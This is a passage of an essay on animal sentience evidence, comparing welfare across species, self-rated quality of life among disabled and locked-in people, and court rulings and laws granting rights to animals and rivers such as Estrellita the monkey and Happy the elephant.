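| 1. Has nociceptors, nerve endings that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Has connections between the nociceptors and those regions | High | High | Low |
| 4. Responds differently to harm after receiving painkillers or anaesthetics | High | Low | Very high |
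| 5. Weighs the risk of harm against a possible reward | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 6. Protects an injury in flexible ways, such as guarding or grooming it | Very high | Medium | Very high |
| 7. Learns by association, and does not merely react more or less strongly to a repeated stimulus | Very high | Very high | High |
| 8. Values pain relief when injured | High | Low | Very low |

On the team's scale, high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria means "very strong" evidence of sentience, five means "strong" and three means "substantial". The evidence was therefore very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs and substantial for cuttlefish. The researchers later lowered their confidence that octopuses meet the last criterion to medium, because of the group missing from Crook's study. The abstract of this update still gives seven criteria for octopuses, but its discussion gives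 six, which would lower the evidence to "strong" on the 2021 scale.

A low rating here means there is little good evidence either way, not that the animal probably fails the test. Scientists have studied octopuses far more than nautiluses, their shelled relatives, which met only one criterion. The totals partly reflect how much scientists have studied each animal, so they aren't scores for how much it can feel.

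Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs injected with acid in one leg rubbed it and held it off the floor, and that some shed it. Morphine changed the crabs' behaviour in other ways but did not reduce these reactions. Barr and Elwood conclude that morphine does not work as a painkiller in crabs, since the crabs attended to the injured leg as an animal in pain would be expected to. The results could also mean that the crabs were not in pain. If Barr and Elwood are right, people know of something that harms crabs but do not yet know how to relieve the pain, much as with octopuses after surgery.

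Knowledge this patchy can still support definite advice. Birch and colleagues were highly confident that pulling the claws off crabs before returning them to the sea causes suffering. They also concluded that nobody could farm octopuses to a high standard of welfare, because octopuses are solitary and often attack one another in confined spaces. But they could not recommend any humane way of killing large numbers of octopuses or squid on fishing boats.

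### Comparing one species with another

In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, Browning (2023), a philosopher who worked on both the 2021 review and its update, imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish to hide among or a heated rock for a lion. The manager may know that each change would help, but to decide which would do more good, the manager also has to know how the lion's pleasure compares with the lungfish's.

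The same difficulty arises within a species. Browning once looked after two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose both eat crayfish, and a measure that combines their calls and heart rates gives Paddy a score of 200 and Sneezy a score of 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or they may enjoy them equally and Paddy may be more excitable. The scores fit both explanations because they depend on both how strongly each otter feels and how strongly it shows its feelings.

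People can compare the otters' enjoyment by assuming that the otters are alike in some respect, but different assumptions can reverse the ranking even when the measurements are the same. If a given score means the same amount of pleasure in every otter, Paddy is enjoying the meal twice as much. But suppose that both otters feel equally good at their highest possible scores, which are 400 for Paddy and 150 for Sneezy. Paddy is then halfway to the maximum and Sneezy is two-thirds of the way, so Sneezy is enjoying the meal more.

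Assumptions of this kind are easier to defend for two otters than for a lion and a lungfish, whose bodies and behaviour have much less in common. A demand experiment would not solve the problem, because it compares only one individual's wants with each other, as the Martian's choices between silence and sleep do. Some researchers try to estimate how good or bad life can be for each species by combining evidence about its brain, behaviour and mental abilities. These estimates also depend on assumptions about how such features relate to the intensity of feeling. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews attempts to count animals' own welfare when governments assess policies, which require comparisons of this sort.

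Browning considers all the available methods imperfect but does not think people should stop making comparisons. The problem matters most when animals compete for something scarce, as the cuttlefish and the seahorse did for the aquarium's spare tank. It matters much less when there is no conflict, since a keeper who can give a mink a pool and a rat a nest does not need to know which will be happier.

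### How disabled people rate their own lives

Griffin said that the only autonomy people understand is human autonomy. But people often misjudge humans whose lives differ from their own, even when those humans can talk.

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Both good and poor ratings depended on whether people had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and kept up harmonious relationships. An observer who noticed only what someone's body could not do would miss most of these factors.

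Nearly half of these people did not rate their lives so highly, so the percentage alone does not show how badly outsiders misjudge. Comparing the two groups' answers is more revealing. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a finding that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff thought they would rate theirs that way if they had such an injury. Gill helped to compile the list for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so it may favour striking results. Even so, such a large gap would be hard to explain by the choice of examples alone.

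Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, and leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition. Of these, 91 replied and 65 answered enough questions to be included. These 65 rated their well-being from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before they became ill. The researchers classed the 47 people (72%) who scored zero or more as happy, and this group had a median score of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

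The other answers were more mixed. Most respondents were comfortable with their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. About 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Of those who answered the question about euthanasia, 7% wished for it.

### Selection and adaptation

The happiest patients may have been the most likely to answer. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the people they left out for incomplete answers tended to have more pain and less education. If all 103 people who did not reply or whom the researchers excluded were unhappy, the proportion of happy people would fall from 72% to 28% (47 of 168). If they were all happy, it would rise to 89%. The survey therefore cannot establish that most people with the condition are happy. But even the lowest figure means that some are, so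 the belief that nobody could be happy in that state is false.

Helpers may also have influenced the answers. Patients needed someone else to record what they communicated, and may not have wanted to tell a wife or nurse how miserable they were. The researchers asked helpers not to interfere, but could not make sure of it.

Adaptation differs from the other explanations because it can make the ratings either misleading or accurate. A patient might call life "good" only in comparison with other patients' lives. The scale reduced this danger by asking people to compare their lives with their own pasts. If illness made them remember the past as better than it was, their present scores would be too low. But patients may also become happier as they find new things to value. Someone who used to care most about football might come to care more about conversation. The illness changed that person's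 preferences, but this doesn't mean the resulting happiness is an illusion.

People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. This could be because people adapt gradually, or because unhappy patients die sooner and so drop out of the sample. Following the same people over time can help to separate the two explanations. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the severity of their disability at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. Deaths cannot explain why any one person's rating went up, but the survivors may still have been the ones who coped best, so the study does not fully rule out the second explanation.

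Later research also supports the claim that outsiders misjudge these lives. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume. But outsiders can also be too optimistic about particular problems. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients had pain that affected their lives, and most of those had not told the clinical staff. A nurse might therefore think a patient's whole life unbearable while missing a treatable pain.

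### Awareness that a bedside examination misses

Doctors usually test whether patients with brain injuries are aware by giving instructions such as "squeeze my hand", but a patient may understand and be unable to move, or even to blink in answer to a question. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such patients at six centres in several countries. They asked people to imagine, for example, playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while a scanner or electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A patient who followed the instructions should show matching brain activity over several minutes.

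Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to instructions, 60 (about 25%) responded in this way. Doctors had already judged some of the 241 to be at least partly conscious, because they could do things like follow an object with their eyes. But the study's percentages imply that roughly a fifth of those diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state also responded.

The brain tests miss many people who can follow instructions. Among 112 patients who could visibly follow instructions or speak, only 38% showed a response on the tests. If the tests missed the same proportion of able patients in the unresponsive group, about 66% of that group might have been able to follow instructions (0.25 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.66). But the groups may well differ, so this figure only illustrates how little a negative result proves.

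The study also does not show how common hidden awareness is among all such patients. The centres did not choose patients at random, many had already survived for months, and the proportion who responded ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. The centres also used different tasks and methods of analysis. These problems make the figure of 25% uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that bedside examinations miss some people who are aware.

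This raises a problem for the argument from ignorance. Suppose a woman has lain in a hospital bed for a year, fully aware, while her doctors believed she was unconscious. If she has a right that staff not discuss her death in front of her as if she could not hear, she had it before a scan revealed that she was aware. Griffin would presumably agree, since he thinks human rights depend on a person's actual capacities. But then the facts about her mind matter whether or not anyone knows them, and the same should be true of a Martian.

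### Kittay's demand for modesty

The American philosopher Eva Kittay has criticised how other philosophers write about people with severe cognitive disabilities, whom Griffin would exclude from human rights. Her daughter Sesha cannot speak and needs help with almost everything. Kittay asks philosophers who use such people as examples to learn about their lives first and to admit what they do not know. Ethics of Care's review of her book *Learning from my daughter* calls this both epistemic and moral humility, and suggests that the title points philosophers to a new source of knowledge.

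One objection is that a mother's love may distort her judgement. Another is that, in the surveys, relatives and carers are among the people who underestimate how good life with locked-in syndrome can be. If families misjudge patients who can answer questions by blinking, they might misjudge someone who has never spoken.

These objections count against treating a carer's word as final, but not against asking for it. Someone who has looked after a woman for forty years may be the only person who knows that she turns her head away when she is tired, or laughs at a particular song. A general verdict on whether her life is worth living is much more open to bias. Kittay's demand is a warning against concluding that a person has nothing to enjoy or communicate merely because a visitor saw no sign of it in an afternoon. It does not require anyone to assume that such a life goes well.

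### The best interpretation of will and preferences

Many countries let a guardian decide what is in a disabled adult's "best interests". In *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the UN treaty on disabled people's rights, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities asks states to abolish this arrangement and help people make their own decisions. If nobody can work out what someone wants despite significant efforts, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

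Suppose a man who does not speak has to move, and his family must choose between a modern building in town and an older one by a river. Under a best-interests rule, his brother might choose the modern building because it has better facilities. Under the committee's standard, the family would first try to let the man choose, perhaps by taking him to both places and watching how he reacts. If that was inconclusive, they would consider what they knew of him. If traffic had always distressed him and being near water had calmed him, the building by the river would be the better interpretation of his preferences, even if his brother could not see the attraction. The committee also requires safeguards against pressure and manipulation by the people who provide support.

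The standard reverses the order that the manageability premise requires. The committee holds that everyone has legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, simply by being human. People then work out what respecting a particular person's wishes involves. The committee treats ignorance as a reason not to take this standing away. It objects to tests of mental capacity partly because they presume "to be able to accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind".

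Paul Skowron, a legal scholar at York, thinks the standard needs more detail. In *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (2019), he argues that the "best" interpretation cannot simply mean the most accurate one, because interpreting people can change them. Taking the man to the river might give him a new preference. That seems acceptable, but wearing down his confidence until he agreed with his brother would not be, even if his brother then described his wishes accurately. Skowron therefore judges the process as well as the result, using the other rights in the treaty as a guide.

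"Interpretation" can also become guessing. If someone has given hardly any sign of what they like, two relatives could offer opposite interpretations, each based on the relative's own tastes. Skowron traces the phrase to a Canadian disability organisation, which accepted that certainty is not always possible but held that some interpretations are always better than others. This seems too optimistic if there is no evidence at all, but such cases are probably rare, because most people who are awake show at least some pleasure or distress.

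The standard remains controversial, and states can disagree with the committee's reading of the treaty, but the committee has not abandoned the standard. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's recommendation that North Korea replace guardianship with support that respects people's will and preferences.

Demand experiments already do something similar for animals by replacing a farmer's opinion about what mink need with evidence of what mink choose. But the committee rejects the best-interests standard only for adults, who, it says, have a right to take risks and make mistakes. An otter may want food that will make it ill, and it cannot understand a warning. Browning doubts that it makes sense to ask what a fully informed otter would choose. An animal's guardian should therefore take its preferences seriously as evidence of what is good for it,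 but sometimes overrule them.

### From what someone wants to what others owe

Even a perfect record of preferences would leave moral questions open. Mink will work hard to reach water, but people also work hard to pay for holidays, and Griffin denied that this gives them a human right to paid ones. Anyone who argues that farmers owe mink a pool must also claim that swimming matters enough to mink to justify the cost. Others might accept the same evidence and conclude that nobody should farm mink at all, or that the mink's frustration matters but the farmer's living matters more.

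An aversion does not by itself create a duty. A dog may hate injections as much as a beating, but a vet who vaccinates it does not wrong it. Vaccination differs from a beating in why the pain is caused and what the dog gains, and we cannot learn either from the dog's reaction. Similarly, Schnell and colleagues say their evidence shows that practices such as netting and farming carry real risks to the welfare of octopuses and their relatives, but they leave others to decide what response would be proportionate.

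In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, Bruno and colleagues found that many patients eventually report being happy. They therefore recommend that doctors delay acting on newly paralysed patients' requests to die until their well-being has had time to settle, which may take a year. This is sensible if the main danger is that people will die because they wrongly predict a miserable future. But a patient could know the survey's results, accept that happiness was likely, and still not want to live through the year it might take or become the person who would be happy at the end of it. About half of the patients who called themselves happy did not want to be resuscitated. Whether doctors may make such a patient wait depends on how much authority people should have over their own lives, which a survey of well-being cannot measure.

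## What happened when laws and courts gave rights to animals and rivers

Judges sometimes have to decide what people owe an animal before scientists or philosophers agree. Ecuador put rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and lawmakers elsewhere have since given legal rights to animals and rivers, usually without first working out everything those rights require. These cases are evidence about Griffin's manageability premise, that a right must have definite content. If officials and judges can act on such rights while still filling in the details, a legal right does not need its full content in advance.

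### A woolly monkey in Ecuador

Ana Beatriz Burbano Proaño, a librarian in Ambato, Ecuador, took in a month-old woolly monkey, named her Estrellita and kept her at home for 18 years. Keeping wild animals without a permit is illegal in Ecuador. In September 2019 officials acting on an anonymous complaint seized Estrellita and took her to a zoo, where she died less than a month later. Nobody told Burbano, and in December she applied for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court decides whether someone's detention is lawful, and asked for a licence to take Estrellita home. When she learned of the death, she asked for the body instead.

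The lower courts turned her down, but the Constitutional Court of Ecuador took up the case. In its *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), seven of the nine judges held that the rights of nature protect individual wild animals. According to Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2023), in *Estrellita the Woolly Monkey and the Ecuadorian Constitutional Court*, these rights had previously covered animals only as species.

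Harvard Law School's animal law programme and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that goes to court on behalf of animals, argued that protecting each animal was the more "manageable rule". If a single animal did not count as part of nature, they said, hunters could take animals one at a time without ever violating nature's rights. Courts would then have to decide whether it took two, ten or a hundred animals to make a violation. Griffin also appealed to the need for manageable claims, but used it to keep the group of right-holders small rather than to enlarge it.

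The court adopted what it called the interspecies principle to work out what an animal's rights contain. Under this principle, an animal's rights depend on the features of its species, such as its life cycle, behaviour and evolutionary history. An Andean condor and a pink Amazonian dolphin both have a right to food, for example, but the condor scavenges and the dolphin mainly eats fish, so protecting that right means different things for each. Some rights belong only to certain species, such as the right to migration routes, which only animals that migrate can have.

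This is much like Martha Nussbaum's proposal to draw up a separate list for each species. It also reverses Griffin's argument from difference. The Ecuadorian judges accepted that animals are not the equals of human beings and need different protection, but concluded that animals should have different rights rather than none.

A second principle, ecological interpretation, limits these rights. Under this principle, a predator that kills its prey does not violate the prey's right to life. The court reasoned that humans are predators too and may therefore farm, hunt and fish for food. It also accepted that people may legitimately keep domesticated animals for clothing, work or recreation, depending on the circumstances.

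This is the weakest part of the judgment. Unlike a jaguar, many people can consider eating something else, and one of the court's own footnotes lists plants and fungi among the sources of the amino acids that humans need. The court had a better argument in the constitution, which gives people a right to food and to benefit from natural resources. But that is a decision about whose interests come first, which does not follow from the biology of any species.

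### From a general right to a particular monkey

The judges held that wild animals have a right to exist, a right not to be captured or traded, and a right to the "free development" of their natural behaviour, which rules out turning them into pets. They then set minimum conditions for anyone who keeps a wild animal. It must have:

- adequate food and water;
- a suitable environment, with shelter and freedom of movement;
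- sanitary conditions that protect its health;
- enough space and company to behave naturally;
- surroundings free of violence and of disproportionate cruelty, fear and distress.

Deciding what should have happened to Estrellita required knowing about her as well as her species. A typical woolly monkey belongs in the forest with its group, but Estrellita had never learned to live with other monkeys, and Burbano argued that she might infect them with diseases caught from people or pets. The court therefore also required officials to study the individual animal before confining it, including its health, its attachment to its keeper, how far it had lost its instincts and whether it posed a biological risk. Officials must also show that no less restrictive measure would protect the animal. The first option is to return it to the wild, and the second is to place it with a suitable keeper.

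The environment ministry had done none of this. It seized Estrellita on 11 September and issued the order for the seizure five days later. The court found that the ministry had violated her right to integrity, which covers mental as well as physical harm, although it had no firm evidence that the seizure contributed to her death. The court did not excuse Burbano either. A vet had found Estrellita malnourished, with worn teeth and patches of missing hair, and the post-mortem report attributed her death to diseases that had developed over years.

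In Ecuador anyone can go to court on behalf of nature, so a representative is easy to find but may not be a good one. Burbano described herself as Estrellita's mother and sincerely wanted her back. The judges said that returning Estrellita to the house would only have been another form of captivity, and that courts must protect an animal's life and freedom as its own rights, whatever people want for it. Feinberg's representatives use their own judgement, and Estrellita's case shows why someone else should check it.

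Judge Carmen Corral Ponce dissented. She thought habeas corpus was for human beings, whose cases courts are supposed to resolve within 48 hours, and that studying a monkey's instincts and prospects would make the procedure slow and ineffective. She also found it contradictory to declare the application inadmissible because it had come to concern a dead animal, yet still find a violation of Estrellita's rights. These are reasonable complaints about the choice of procedure, but they do not show that courts could not handle the same questions in a slower procedure.

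The ruling came too late to help Estrellita. The court gave the ministry 60 days to write rules for seizing and keeping wild animals, and the national ombudsman six months to draft an animal rights bill, which the legislature then had two years to debate and pass. Verfassungsblog's *Monkeys in Their Own Right* (2022) welcomed the judgment as a major step towards making the rights of nature concrete. Hart's open texture did not stop the court from recognising a clear case. The judgment left much undecided, but an official who read it would know to examine a monkey before seizing it, and a keeper would know that a bad diet violated its rights.

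### Elephants in New York and Colorado

Five months later New York's highest court reached the opposite result. Happy, an Asian elephant captured in the wild at about a year old, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. Her companion Grumpy died in 2002 after an attack by other elephants, and a later companion fell ill and died in 2006. The zoo then housed Happy apart from its only other remaining elephant, Patty, because the two did not get along. The Nonhuman Rights Project applied for habeas corpus so that Happy could move to a sanctuary.

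In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*, the court refused an application for habeas corpus by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings "because they are humans". She added that granting the application would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", since it might threaten farming, medical research and the keeping of pets. Wills (2022) reports in *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022* that a lower court had already warned of "a labyrinth of questions" that judges were badly placed to answer.

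DiFiore listed some of these questions: which species could use the procedure, who could apply on an animal's behalf, what would make a lawful confinement unjust, and when release would be feasible. They closely resemble the worry behind the manageability premise, but they do not come from difficulty in understanding elephants. All the judges accepted that elephants are intelligent, and the majority did not dispute expert evidence that they remember, solve problems and feel empathy. The argument from ignorance therefore played little part in the decision. The majority feared having to apply the same reasoning to animals that people use every day.

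Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that courts deal with such questions one case at a time. He would have let a trial court weigh the value of keeping Happy in the zoo against that of releasing her. When the majority objected that this left too much to a judge's opinion of where an animal would be "better off", he pointed out that judges decide the same thing about children in custody disputes. DiFiore herself noted in her opinion that New York courts may consider a pet's best interests when deciding who keeps it after a divorce. If a judge can decide which spouse a dog would be better off with, it is hard to see why a judge could not also consider an elephant's interests.

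Wilson also recalled the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man whom an English court freed through habeas corpus in 1772. Thousands of people were enslaved in England at the time, but only two others gained their freedom in such proceedings in the following year. This suggests that one successful case need not lead to many others, but also that a single victory can do little for everyone else in the same position. DiFiore called the comparison between enslaved people and an elephant "odious". Both dissenters denied that they were equating the two, and argued that courts had used habeas corpus for people whom the law did not then treat as full persons.

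The majority had a better argument about pigs and chickens, which often live in much tighter confinement than Happy did. Wilson answered that domestic animals are genetically suited to living with people. That may be true of a dog in a house, but it does not follow that a pig is suited to a crate too small to turn round in. Wilson's reasoning would probably apply to some farm animals, given enough evidence. That is an objection only if the way people treat those animals is acceptable, and the cost of changing that treatment does not show that it is.

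Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, accused the majority of circular reasoning. The majority held that human beings have the right to liberty because they are human, and gave no further reason why other autonomous animals lack it. Rivera was right as a matter of moral argument. DiFiore could answer that her own opinion described New York law, under which no court had ever treated an animal as a person with a right to liberty, and that any change was up to the legislature.

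Colorado's supreme court reached the same result in January 2025, when it voted 6-0 to reject the Nonhuman Rights Project's application in a case about five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo named Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the application included supporting statements from several biologists. ABA Journal reported that the judges said the matter "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", and that their answer did not depend on their regard for the animals.

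According to ArcaMax, the judges also reasoned that even if the elephants were persons, nobody had shown that their confinement was unlawful, because the law allows zoos to display animals this way. The elephants would therefore have lost even if the biologists had been right about everything. A statement by Cheyenne Mountain Zoo quotes the court as saying that every such application by the group had failed, for the same or very similar reasons.

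### Liberty for an animal that cannot be released

The Nonhuman Rights Project asked only to move Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. After almost a lifetime in captivity, she could not safely return to the wild. DiFiore took the request as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to liberty, since she would remain confined.

That inference seems mistaken. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia cannot live alone, and her son asks a court to move her from a locked ward to a home where she can walk in the garden. He is asking for as much liberty as she can safely use, not conceding that she has no claim to it. An elephant could have a similar right not to be confined more than its own safety and that of others require. Rivera cited earlier New York cases in which habeas corpus could be used to move a prisoner to a different kind of institution, so the idea had some precedent.

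A right of this kind has a clearer meaning for Happy than "liberty" alone. Her enclosure covered about an acre. The sanctuary that offered to take her had 2,300 acres of grassland, woods and water, though no single elephant would have had all of it. In the wild, Asian elephants may range over 125 square miles.

More space would not necessarily have made Happy's life better. The zoo's chief vet said the move would cause "substantial stress" and could endanger her health, and another official said she had reacted badly even to short moves within the zoo. The sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity do not always get along. The experts on the other side had described elephants in general, not Happy's own circumstances. The Ecuadorian court found much the same gap in the evidence in Estrellita's case, and Wilson wanted a trial judge to fill it in Happy's case by hearing evidence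 from both sides.

If the evidence showed that the move would probably kill Happy, a right to liberty might require giving her more room and choice at the zoo. If it showed that she would recover from the journey in a month and then live among other elephants for years, the same right would support moving her. The content of the right would depend on facts that nobody had yet established, but a court would know which facts to look for.

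Wilson's proposal to weigh Happy's interests against those of the zoo and society is harder to reconcile with a right to liberty. If enough paying visitors could outweigh her claim, the right would give her little protection. He thought the zoo's interest was slight because it had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants, but a popular young elephant at another zoo might do worse under his test. Ecuador requires officials to show that confinement is the least restrictive way to protect the animal, which is a stricter rule and easier to apply.

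### Laws that list what they protect

Legislators can spare judges some of this work by stating what a right contains. In March 2023 Panama passed Law 371, which gives sea turtles and their habitats a right to live and move freely in a healthy environment. The law lists threats that the turtles should be free from, including pollution, accidental capture in fishing gear, coastal development, unregulated tourism and climate change. The list is open-ended, so it can cover dangers that nobody had noticed in 2023.

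Naming threats is a sensible way to write a right for an animal that people only partly understand. The owner of a beach hotel can at least learn from the law that building on the coast can violate the turtles' rights. But the owner may not know what to do until someone finds out which lights are harmful and puts the answer into a regulation. Climate change, also on the list, is more difficult because the beaches would still get hotter even if Panama cut its own emissions to zero.

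In late 2025 two Peruvian municipalities, Satipo and Nauta, adopted ordinances recognising rights for the Amazon's stingless bees. These bees pollinate many forest plants, and Indigenous communities keep them for honey and medicine. The ordinances list rights to exist and flourish, to maintain healthy populations, to live in an unpolluted habitat and a stable climate, and to be represented in legal proceedings.

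A municipality can restrict pesticides and protect the trees where the bees nest, but it cannot provide a stable climate, so that part of the right is more an aspiration than a claim on the town. The ordinance's right to "healthy populations" might protect the species without protecting individual bees, since a beekeeper could destroy one colony without harming the population. That may be reasonable if individual bees have no experiences, but if they do, it leaves out those who would suffer.

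New Zealand specified less about the content of a right and more about who should work it out. The Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 settled a long-running claim by the Māori tribes of the Whanganui River. It recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua, and makes it a legal person. Two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government, speak for it and promote its health and wellbeing. An advisory group supports them, and a larger group of local people and organisations prepares a strategy for the river.

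The Act also sets out four values to guide these bodies, including that the river sustains the people and life around it and that the people and the river are inseparable. A judge could not work out from these values how much water a farmer may take. The guardians use them to decide what matters and negotiate the details. The Act preserves existing private property rights and leaves rights to the water itself unchanged, so power companies kept their permits to divert water when the river became a legal person.

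| Holder | Right to what | How people fill in the content | Who speaks for the holder | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrellita and other wild animals, Ecuador | Life, integrity and natural behaviour | Features of the species, study of the individual, later rules | Anyone | The court found violations after her death and ordered new rules |
| Happy, New York | Liberty (claimed) | Case by case, on Wilson's view | Nonhuman Rights Project | Refused, 5–2 |
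| Five elephants, Colorado | Liberty (claimed) | The court did not need to decide | Nonhuman Rights Project | Refused, 6–0 |
| Sea turtles and their habitats, Panama | Life and free movement in a healthy environment | An open list of threats, then regulation | Any citizen | National law since 2023 |
| Stingless bees, two Peruvian municipalities | Existence, healthy populations and habitat | A list of rights, then local policy | Human representatives | Local ordinances since 2025 |
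| Whanganui River, New Zealand | The rights of a legal person | Four values and a river strategy | Two guardians | Guardians took office; existing water rights continued |

### Whales and what they communicate

Better knowledge of whales could change what their legal protection requires. Sperm whales exchange patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 researchers working with Project CETI, which uses machine learning to study these sounds, reported that whales vary the rhythm and tempo of codas, sometimes add extra clicks, and combine these features in many ways. The research showed that the system has more structure than people had recognised, but did not establish what any coda means.

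The legal scholar César Rodríguez-Garavito, the biologist David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, and their colleagues have argued that research on whale communication could strengthen existing law and support new rights for whales. American law already forbids most harassment of marine mammals, which includes disrupting behaviour such as migration, nursing, breeding and feeding. The definition does not mention communication, but its list of behaviours is not exhaustive. If researchers found that whales use certain codas to keep a group together, a regulator would have a stronger case for treating engine noise that drowns them out as harassment, without any change to the statute.

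In 2024, Māori and other Polynesian leaders signed a declaration that recognises whales as legal persons, with rights that include freedom of movement and a healthy environment. The declaration does not bind governments, but it shows that people can state a right for whales in general terms without first translating what whales communicate.

Making protection depend too much on translation is risky. If researchers had to show that whales had something like a language before people protected them from noise, quieter animals would be at a disadvantage, and so would whales if the research failed. Noise can stop a whale from feeding, whatever its clicks mean. Understanding the codas would help people discover harms they had missed, but people can recognise the obvious ones without it.

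### Vague wording, weak enforcement and mistaken guardians

Critics of these laws can fairly say that some of the wording is very loose. The Ecuadorian court forbade "disproportionate" cruelty, which leaves open how much cruelty is proportionate. A precise law that never mentions rights may protect animals better. New York bans most elephant performances, and a circus owner can understand that rule more easily than a right to the free development of natural behaviour.

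Specific bans and general rights can work together, however. A ban on performances protects elephants only from performing, and when a new threat appears, someone has to persuade the legislature to act again. A general right gives people a reason to challenge the new threat in court. In 2021, Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in the Los Cedros forest. The constitution did not mention that forest, but the court could work out what protecting it required.

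Weak enforcement is a more serious problem, and better wording would not always solve it. Ecuador's judges could order the legislature to pass a law, but they could not write it themselves. Peru's ordinances apply only within two municipalities, but pesticides and smoke can cross municipal boundaries. New Zealand's guardians can influence new decisions about the river but cannot simply cancel old permits. In each case, the people carrying out the law have limited power, and that would be true even if they understood the bees or the river perfectly.

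It is also hard to tell how much the rights themselves achieve. If turtles do better after 2023, the reason might be that fishing declined or that Panama hired more wardens, and an ordinary conservation law might have had the same effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without such rights over many years. A handful of recent cases can show that courts and officials can use these rights, but not that these rights usually protect animals better than other laws do.

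Guardians may also mistake their own aims for those of the being they represent. Burbano wanted Estrellita at home, and a campaigning group may want a famous case more than the best outcome for one elephant. Cheyenne Mountain Zoo accused the Nonhuman Rights Project of using sensational lawsuits to attract donations. The zoo had an obvious interest in making this accusation and in keeping the elephants, so neither side was a neutral judge of what the elephants needed.

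An animal's guardians can find evidence that they have misjudged what is good for it. If Happy had moved to the sanctuary, stopped eating and avoided the other elephants, her supporters would have had to admit that something was wrong. A river's guardians cannot discover their mistakes in this way, which leads to the strongest objection to giving rivers rights.

### Whether a river has anything to protect

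Under Feinberg's interest principle, a river cannot have rights, just as the Taj Mahal cannot. A river does not want to reach the sea. Damming it may be terrible for eels that migrate upstream and excellent for fish that live in still water, but it is hard to see how it could be good or bad for the river itself.

The law already treats companies as persons although they feel nothing, so a river can be a legal person too. This does not show that the river has a moral right, since companies are useful legal devices that serve the people behind them. Legal personality may likewise be a useful way to protect the people and animals that depend on the Whanganui, including its eels. People would then owe the underlying moral duties to them rather than to the river.

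The Māori tribes who negotiated the settlement regard the river as an ancestor, and the Act recognises it as a living whole with spiritual as well as physical elements. Anyone who accepts this view will think that Feinberg misdescribes both the river and its people by separating them. People who reject it can still think that New Zealand was right to respect the tribes' relationship with the river after a long history of ignoring it. But that reason depends on what people owe the tribes, so it would not support rights for an uninhabited river on another planet.

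The objection is much weaker for animals. Estrellita could be hungry, frightened or ill, whatever the law called her. Ecuador's court placed her rights under the rights of nature, alongside those of forests and rivers, which had the practical advantage of relying on existing constitutional text. But this also obscured the difference between a monkey, whose suffering matters to the monkey, and a river, which does not suffer. Bees are a less certain case because people still disagree about whether they feel anything.

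### Why legal rights do not settle moral ones

The Whanganui River has legal rights, two guardians and a procedure for working out what it is owed, although it probably has no interests. Every judge acknowledged that Happy the elephant had interests, but she had no legal right to liberty. So a legal right can be manageable even when its holder may have no corresponding moral right, and a court can refuse a legal right to a being that may well have a moral one.

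Legislators could also vote to change either result. If Ecuador removed the rights of nature from its constitution, wild animals would lose the legal rights that the court found there, but it would still be wrong, for the same reasons, to let a monkey go hungry for years. Elephants would likewise have been no more capable of suffering if two more New York judges had sided with Wilson.

Court rulings can still provide evidence against a factual claim behind a moral argument. Ecuador's judgment is a counterexample to the argument that animals cannot have rights because nobody could ever apply them. The judges identified violations, rejected the wishes of a mistaken representative and told officials what to do next time, while leaving many details open. Someone who thinks moral rights depend on more than workable rules, such as normative agency or membership of a moral community, can accept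 all of this and still deny that Estrellita had moral rights.
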